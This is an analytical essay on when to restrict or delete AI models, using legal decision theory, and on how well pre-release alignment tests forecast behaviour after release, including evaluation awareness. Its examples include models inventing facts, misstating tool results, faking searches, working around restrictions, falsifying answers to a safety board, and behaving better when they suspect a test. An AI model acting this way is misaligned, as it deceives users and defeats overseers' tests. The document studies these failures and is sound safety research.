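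People require different probabilities before acting because they weigh the harms differently. Jellema cites a survey on physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which the median former patient thought one needless use was as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when necessary. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. By Kaplan's formula, the patient would require a probability above 99% and the psychiatrist about 12.5%. Customers who rely on an AI model and people whom it might harm could easily disagree as much.

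### Is a 15% risk enough?

Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one. Restriction is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 15%, counting a needless restriction as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.15 × 20 = 3 units if the developer does nothing and 0.85 units if it restricts the model.

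Now suppose the developer is considering deleting the model, and a needless deletion would be as bad as failing to delete a model that would misbehave. Deletion is then justified only if the probability of misbehavior is above 50%, so a 15% risk isn't enough. The two errors could be equally bad because nobody may be able to rebuild a deleted model, and because a model the developer has already shelved poses only a small remaining danger, such as theft of its weights.

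Kaplan's formula counts only errors, but correct decisions have consequences too. The law professor Laurence Tribe proposed a version in 1971 that covers all four outcomes. If $U$ is the value of an outcome, the threshold is

$$\frac{U_{\text{harmless, left alone}} - U_{\text{harmless, restricted}}}{(U_{\text{dangerous, restricted}} - U_{\text{dangerous, left alone}}) + (U_{\text{harmless, left alone}} - U_{\text{harmless, restricted}})}$$

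The numerator is the value lost by a needless restriction, and the first bracket in the denominator is the value gained by a needed one. One proposal for criminal trials that Jellema discusses assigns −10 to a false conviction, −1 to a false acquittal, 1 to a true conviction and 0 to a true acquittal. The threshold is then 10/12, or 83%, even though a false conviction still counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, as in Blackstone's ratio. Other plausible values for the correct verdicts give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

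Kaplan's shorter formula needs correcting for AI models, because restricting a model deprives customers of useful work even when the model really is dangerous. If that loss is the same whether or not the model is dangerous, the threshold becomes $N/M$. This raises the threshold from 4.8% to 5% in the restriction example, which hardly matters, but from 50% to 100% in the deletion example, so no forecast could justify deletion. The shorter formula is safe to use when a miss is much worse than a needless measure, but misleading when the two are about equally bad.

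The decision-maker still has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Jellema tries the method on an imaginary law that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment center for up to two years. When a missed offender was counted as ten times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention came out at about 10%. Jellema found that far too low, raised the harm of needless detention to 70% of the harm of a miss, and got a threshold of about 50%, which seemed reasonable. Adjusting the inputs until the answer looks right is a recognized method in philosophy, called reflective equilibrium. It makes people state assumptions that others can challenge. But the formula then works mainly as a check on consistency, and someone who found 10% reasonable could keep the original inputs.

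### Partial measures and further tests

Most measures prevent only part of the harm. If a measure prevents a fraction $e$ of it, and costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous, it does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{1}{eR}$$

When $R$ is 20, a restriction that prevents half the harm is justified only if the risk is above 10%. If it prevents only a quarter of the harm, the risk must be above 20%, so a 15% risk would not justify it.

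A measure that passes this threshold is better than nothing, but another measure may be better still. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, raises the complaint that a court can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the likelihood of guilt. A developer, by contrast, can choose from a range of measures. In the table, which uses invented numbers, an unchecked dangerous model does 100 units of harm. The last four columns give the total expected loss, which is the loss the measure itself causes plus the harm it fails to prevent.

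| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | 1% risk | 5% risk | 15% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 1 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 41 |
| Restricted access | 5 | 90% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Shelving | 12 | All | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deletion | 100 | All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 15%, restricting access is best. At 8%, restricting access is better than doing nothing (5.8 against 8), but monitoring is best, at 5. This is similar to the legal rule that the state must use the least restrictive measure that works, except that a slightly less effective measure is acceptable if it is much less burdensome.

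The developer could also wait and run a second test. If this test is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would flag about 106 of the 585 models that the first test flagged, and 81 of those 106 would be dangerous. It would pass about 479, of which nine would be dangerous. After a second flag, the risk is 77%, and shelving the model is best, with a loss of 12. After a pass, the risk is about 2%, and the developer can release the model at an expected loss of 1.9. The average loss, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 3.7, compared with 6.5 for restricting access at once.

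So the second test is worth running if the total loss from running it, including any loss from the delay, is no more than 2.8 units. If the model is still unreleased, the delay only loses the developer some business. If a million people are already using it, a dangerous model can do harm during the testing, and the developer would do better to restrict access first and then test.

### What if the harm could be catastrophic?

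As $R$ grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If a miss would be a million times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Hardly any model could meet that standard. If 1% of models are dangerous, a model would have to pass five independent tests as good as the one in the example. In practice the tests would probably share some blind spot, and if even one in a thousand dangerous models would pass them all because of it, passing more tests can't bring the risk down to one in a million.

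Some people would accept that conclusion. Under the moderate form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains roughly this version, but requires the measures to be cost-effective. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, defends a stronger version for risks of ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that gains can make up for losses over time, which is impossible after ruin. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 models independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

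The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. If a regulator must forbid anything that might cause serious harm, it must also forbid its own regulation, which might cause serious harm too. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A model that could help criminals find flaws in hospital software could also help hospitals fix them, but someone who vividly imagines the attack may not think of the repairs.

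Kaplan's formula can take account of this. Let $K$ be the harm of a catastrophe, $p$ the chance that releasing the model leads to one, and $q$ the chance that withholding it does. Withholding the model is better when $pK > qK + N$, or

$$p > q + \frac{N}{K}$$

However large $K$ becomes, the threshold falls no lower than $q$. If withholding the model carries a one-in-100,000 risk, a one-in-a-million risk from releasing it is no reason to withhold it.

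Defenders of precaution have answered Sunstein in several ways. One is the consistency requirement in the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Under this requirement, a precaution is justified only if the same version of the principle would not forbid it because of its side effects. A one-month delay for testing would usually pass, since it is hard to see how the delay could cause a disaster, but a permanent ban on all new models might not.

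Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would limit the principle to realistic threats where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the alternatives to precaution could end in disaster. Sunstein also accepts a special principle for catastrophes, provided that regulators consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

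Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Some people would readily give up a slightly better chatbot, but a patient waiting for a drug that a model might help discover could gain a great deal. Steel's test works better, though it still depends on estimates of $p$ and $q$, and at one in 100,000 those estimates are mostly guesswork.

A threshold that every model exceeds also fails to distinguish between models. Acting on it amounts to a general rule for the whole industry, like a building code, and a regulator should defend it as one. Such a rule would probably begin with cheap measures, such as monitoring and protecting the weights from theft. In the table, monitoring costs 1 and halves the harm. If a catastrophe were a million times as bad as the cost of monitoring, monitoring would be worthwhile at any risk above two in a million. Shelving a model would have to prevent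 enough of the harm that monitoring misses to justify its extra cost. With harm on that scale it often would, unless shelving created other dangers. Catastrophic stakes therefore make a strong case for precautions with few side effects, but a much weaker one for stopping every model.

### How a threshold changes what developers do

Kaplan's rule aims to limit the harm in each case that arises. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that the rule also affects which cases arise. If courts demand less evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones that might look harmful. He argues that the best standard balances these two effects and depends on almost none of the considerations behind the traditional standards. For example, if a rule deterred everyone from committing a certain crime, anyone the courts still convicted of it would be innocent. The rule would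 look terrible judged case by case, even though it might be doing a great deal of good.

A low threshold for restricting AI models could deter developers from using training methods that tend to produce misalignment. It could also discourage them from building useful models that might wrongly fail a test. Unlike most criminal defendants, developers can also limit the evidence against themselves, by running fewer alignment tests.

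Take 10,000 models with a 1% base rate of danger, and suppose that a regulator restricts access to every model the test flags but leaves untested models alone. Using the costs in the table:

- Without testing, 100 dangerous models do 10,000 units of harm.
- With testing, the regulator restricts 585 models at a cost of 2,925 units. The ten dangerous models that pass do 1,000 units of harm, and the 90 restricted ones still do 900. The total loss is 4,825 units.

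Testing cuts the total loss by more than half, even if most of the restricted models are harmless. But developers may not gain from testing if they bear the whole loss from the restrictions while most of the harm falls on other people. They lose 2,925 units by testing and prevent 8,100 units of harm, so they gain only if they would have borne more than about 36% of that harm themselves, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

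Chemical manufacturers have faced a similar incentive. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wendy Wagner argued that American law rewarded companies for not studying whether their products were dangerous, because injured people had to prove that a product had harmed them and often couldn't without the missing research.

A regulator could require tests and treat an untested model as if it had failed. The developer could still choose a test likely to miss problems, or stop testing as soon as the model passed. Outside testers would make this harder if they could choose the tests and see all the results.

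It would also help if the regulator required only closer monitoring of flagged models. This would impose losses of 585 units and prevent 4,500 units of harm, so developers would gain from testing if they bore more than 13% of the harm, instead of 36%. In any single case, restricting access is a better response to a 15% risk than monitoring, because it leaves a smaller expected loss. But if the stricter rule led developers to stop testing, the loss would be 10,000 units, compared with 6,085 under monitoring.

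## How well do alignment tests predict what a model does after release?

A regulator who restricts every model with a risk above 5% needs tests that can tell 5% from 1%. To measure a test's accuracy, someone has to record a forecast, release the model and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI did this in 2026 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Its forecasts of common, minor misbehavior were fairly accurate, with some large errors. Rare and serious acts are much harder to forecast this way.

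### What each test takes in and produces

The simplest method is a fixed test set, a list of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Every model gets the same prompts, so developers can compare the models' percentage scores. OpenAI uses these tests to measure known risks, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing a prompt for it. Some of its prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 failed 29% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but Williams and colleagues found harassment in only about 70 of every 100,000 of its real replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use.

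In a staged scenario, testers put the model in a fictional situation with tools and a temptation to misbehave, then measure the share of runs in which it does. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut (a honeypot) in some difficult hacking problems. Testers can stage situations that almost never come up in ordinary use, but they have to guess how often those situations will arise.

An adversarial audit starts with a list of worrying behaviors to look for. The auditor, a person or another AI model, talks to the model over many turns and changes tactics until something goes wrong. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes Petri, a tool the AI company Anthropic built to audit models for deception, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. An audit produces transcripts, often with scores. It can prove that a failure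 is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often the failure will occur, because ordinary users don't push nearly as hard.

Developers also monitor a model while their own staff use it. People or programs read the record of what the model did and report incidents. OpenAI learned this way that its long-running model kept working around restrictions, a behavior its earlier tests had missed. Monitoring real work can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only after they have happened. Programmers at an AI company also aren't typical users.

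Deployment simulation, which produces a forecast rate, also uses real conversations, but it replays old ones, so a bad reply reaches nobody.

### Twenty kinds of misbehavior, forecast and counted

Williams and colleagues had the new model reply to a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. An automated audit first searched these simulated replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody had listed before. The researchers then settled on a grading instruction for each kind, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, used the same instructions to grade the simulated replies and, after release, real ones.

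The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out conversations with attached files and those from business customers, users of the coding tool Codex, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, 11 were types of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done.

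The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. The researchers compared simulation with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover nine of the 11 types of forbidden content. Over three changes of model, the real rate of one of these nine types rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

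Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the reconstructions. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong, they gave no direction because neither the old model nor the new one failed any prompt about extremism. Still, the two methods gave different results in five cases, and simulation was right in all five.

The 92% figure covers only behaviors whose rates turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before release which those will be. A developer needs to know how often a large change in simulation will be followed by a large change in real use, which is like a test's positive predictive value rather than its sensitivity. In the published figures for the nine types of content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them, but by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 7.

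The researchers also forecast the rates themselves. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviors, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
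| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some forecasts were very good. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

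The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, across 20 behaviors for each of three models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 60 points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The researchers used the logarithms of the rates, so the difference between 1 and 10 incidents counts as much as the difference between 10 and 100. With a correlation of 0.91, a straight line through the forecasts accounts for about 83% (0.91 squared) of the variation in the logarithms of the actual rates.

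This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. It would be a perfect 1 even if every forecast were a tenth of the true rate. Some behaviors are also far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew GPT-5.2's record could have guessed that inventing facts would be much more common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

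### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the assumption that the previous model's rates would continue. They scored each method by how surprising it made the outcome. If a behavior occurred $K$ times in $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score was

$$-\frac{K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower scores were better. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the prediction. The p-value was 0.66. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to simulation about two times in three.

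This average depends heavily on a few behaviors. Compared with the old rate, simulation lost the most accuracy on inventing facts, where it forecast less than half of the real rate, and gained almost as much on misstated tool results. Without the calculator trick in the last row of the table, the two methods would have been nearly equal in accuracy. Simulation did better where rates changed. It came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't tell in advance which behaviors will change, so it can't use simulation just for those and old rates for the rest.

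An earlier version of the analysis gave a better result for simulation, the researchers' own method, because someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of inventing facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The researchers corrected the mistake and reported both results.

The calculator trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, produced the largest error. The simulation forecast 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of only about three, and reusing old rates was off by at most about fivefold for any of the 20 behaviors. If OpenAI had set a limit of 5 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily and then misbehaved at seven times the limit after release. An error of this size does little damage when the behavior is faking a search, but it could be very expensive if the behavior were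 deleting customers' files.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, and the researchers calculate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have had a worst error of about 2.5-fold. They suspect the cause was the software that ran the model in the simulation, which differed from the software that handles real traffic, and they have since fixed the discrepancy. The fix may well work, but confirming that requires comparing another round of forecasts with outcomes.

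Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that simulation can find new kinds of misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, the automated audit found the behavior in the replies. This is only one success, and the behavior was fairly common.

The same AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it overlooks some type of lie, it will probably do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader often detects deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before replying. It would miss more deception if future models' notes revealed less.

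The misbehavior rates being predicted also changed while a model was in use, often by more than they differed between one model and the next. This may be because people were asking for different things, or because OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions.

### Agents and the systems around them

Simulating an agent that edits files and runs programs is harder, because each step depends on what earlier steps did to the computer. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

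They then showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the simulation can look real to an AI model, but this is weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

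OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work to test GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Comparing two models is probably more reliable than forecasting how often one will misbehave, because a flaw in the simulation that affects both equally will cancel out. But Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the apparent improvement may be undetected misbehavior. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

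Forecasting is harder still for outside researchers, because they can't see a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the forecast. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but much too rough for a limit such as 5 per 100,000. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is presumably because people in 2023 mostly used ChatGPT for short chats.

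Tests of agents can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, looking at moments in long tasks when an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and this seems to be partly because of what they believed the tests were for. The gap was much larger for some models than for others, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A developer that relied on such a test alone might restrict a model that would have behaved acceptably.

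A more basic objection is that a model never works alone. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a system in use as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything built around them (instructions, memory, tools and the screen the user sees), and $C$ is the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system will behave more safely with identical weights, so no test of the weights alone can reveal the difference.

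The researchers tested the idea by giving three models the same kinds of tasks under four sets of instructions. Two people scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions applied. One of the scores, from 0 to 2, measured how well a reply helped the user check it. Instructions to support checking raised the average for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works on one model will work on another. But helping users check a reply is very different from refraining from sabotage, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's surroundings affect its misalignment. The large effect of pressure in *PropensityBench* suggests that they can matter a great deal.

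One reply is that only tests of the model itself let people compare developers, because every finished system is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparisons are important, and propose testing each model in the same fixed surroundings and stating what those were. Deployment simulation partly meets their objection, because it reproduces much of what surrounds the model in ChatGPT. But a forecast based on ChatGPT conversations may be badly wrong for a hospital that builds its own system around the same weights.

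Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss misbehavior that occurs inside the company during development. Its example is a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which arose long before outsiders would usually test. A forecast about released models does not cover that period. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of a model.

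### What can a clean record rule out?

Suppose testers read 100,000 replies and find no incidents. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be too low to have shown up yet. If the rate is $p$ and the replies are independent, the chance that $n$ replies contain no incident is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

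$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model doesn't misbehave in 100,000 test replies, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehavior is below about 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll do the same calculation in reverse and find that at a true rate of 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one incident. The table applies this to a model that writes a million replies a day.

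| Clean replies in testing | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 in 100,000 | 300 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | About 1 a year |

The rule of three assumes that testers will recognize an incident even if it occurs only once. Williams and colleagues more cautiously assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could then rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000, which is nearly seven times the limit the rule would have given. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation itself to measure, in practice, anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

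This hardly matters for small faults, since thirty needless requests for confirmation a day would bother almost nobody. But the worse an act is, the lower the rate that people can tolerate, and halving that rate doubles the number of clean replies needed. To be 95% confident that a model writing a million replies a day would cause less than one catastrophe per decade, testers would need about 11 billion clean replies. Even then, replaying ordinary conversations can't show what a model would do with an opportunity that never comes up in them.

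Testers can need far fewer trials if they stage the dangerous situation. The chance of a harmful act in a given conversation is the chance that the opportunity arises multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. Suppose that one conversation in a million gives a model an opportunity to switch off its monitoring unseen. If testers stage that opportunity 10,000 times and the model never takes it, the rule of three limits its chance of doing so to about 3 in 10,000. The overall limit is then about 3 in 10 billion, and random sampling would need 10 billion clean replies to match it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations similarly include more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

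Testers can run fewer tests if they stage the opportunity to misbehave, but this depends on two assumptions. They have to know roughly how often the opportunity will arise after release, which is difficult for a model with new abilities. The model must also behave in the staged situation as it would in the real one, which is doubtful if it can recognize a test.

Common misbehavior might also help predict rare misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll had an AI judge look for any misalignment in 15 models' replies to ordinary WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, which stages much more serious situations. The two methods ranked the 11 in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The rankings may agree because a model that is honest about small things is less likely to undermine its overseers. They may also agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects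 ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and too much willingness to comply, so that both methods measure much the same thing. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Until someone finds out, a good record in everyday conversation is weak evidence that a model won't commit catastrophic acts.

### Are these forecasts better than forecasts about people?

In some ways, OpenAI could check its forecasts better than researchers could check predictions of violence. Police never hear about many assaults, but a developer can have a grader read every reply in its sample and learn the outcomes within weeks instead of years. OpenAI also compared how much misbehavior it predicted with how much occurred. Most studies of the risk assessment tools used in sentencing don't report that comparison.

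However, researchers have tested this method on far fewer cases than sentencing instruments, which they have tested on hundreds of thousands of people. The study contains 1.3 million conversations, but it tests forecasts for only three new models, all from one company and all fairly similar to the models before them. That leaves three past cases for judging whether the method will work on the next model. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 come from a two-week period that began a week after its release. A tendency that depends on users finding new ways to work with a model could easily take longer to appear.

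OpenAI's staff also designed the method, made the forecasts and judged the results. Among studies of risk assessment tools for people, those co-written by a tool's developers tended to report better accuracy than independent ones. Registering forecasts in advance reduces the risk of overstated accuracy but doesn't remove it. Independent checks of OpenAI's tests have begun. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the research organization Transluce agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks examining how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task).

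Very simple forecasts have also matched or beaten more elaborate ones, for both people and models. Reusing an old model's rates worked about as well overall as simulating the new model. For the Baxstrom patients, predicting no violence produced fewer errors than the rule did. In both cases the more elaborate forecast still contained useful information.

Selective labels are a problem for models too. Researchers could check the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only because OpenAI released those models, and the models that look worst before release are the most likely to be missing from such comparisons. A method that is accurate for models that seem safe could therefore be badly wrong about models that seem dangerous, and the published comparisons would not show it.

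Courts accidentally provided some of the missing evidence about people when they ordered the release of patients whom psychiatrists had wanted to keep confined. Nobody has released a shelved model in this way, and doing so to test a forecast could harm its users. A developer can still replay new conversations with the shelved model and repeat the original tests with better tools. If the bad results disappear when the simulation becomes more realistic, the first forecast was probably a false alarm.

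## What can a test show if the model knows it is a test?

Repeating a shelved model's tests is informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use, and newer models often recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The institute describes its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures.

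Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the research group Neo Research found it in two Chinese companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, a forecast based on that test will be too favorable or too harsh.

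### How researchers measure it

Researchers can search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

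Researchers can also show a model a finished conversation in a fresh session and ask it directly whether the conversation was real or a test. The answer shows whether the model can tell the difference, but not whether it considered the question during the original conversation.

A third approach looks inside the model for activity associated with treating a situation as a test, even when the model writes nothing about it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic used a stricter count for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judge scored the internal signals in each audit transcript from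 1 to 10, and that a score of 6 or more meant the signals were linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2. For one, they questioned the model directly, and for the other two, they read its chain of thought. The last row of the table counts what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

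| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, asked directly, calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The second copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as questions laid out like an exam. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

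### Mentioning a test, believing in it and acting on it

The 96% figure counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it behaved better as a result.

A model may discuss tests at length in its notes without believing that it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI studied how metagaming grew during the training of the company's o3 model and found that explicit mentions of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and its reasoning could be so tangled that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

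More reasoning about oversight did not reliably go with better conduct. In one scenario, the model privately fills in a survey about upgrades it might receive, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in this scenario, but by the end it falsified the copy about as often as at the start.

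To measure how believing it is being tested affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change what the model is likely to believe and keep everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by giving models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

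The author calls these results very tentative, since they come from one task and a couple of days' work. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint about what the testers wanted. Still, a forecast needs this kind of experiment. Cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 measures awareness at length but gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has also studied what happens when researchers suppress the internal signals of awareness.

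### What awareness does to a forecast

The rate of misbehavior in a test is an average of two rates. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. Then

$$r_{\text{test}} = s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_u$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs. It behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. The perfect behavior and the 5% misbehavior rate are invented for illustration. The measured misbehavior rate would be 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. If the model suspected a test in only 5% of real conversations, it would misbehave in about 4.75% of them, nearly 24 times the rate forecast from the test.

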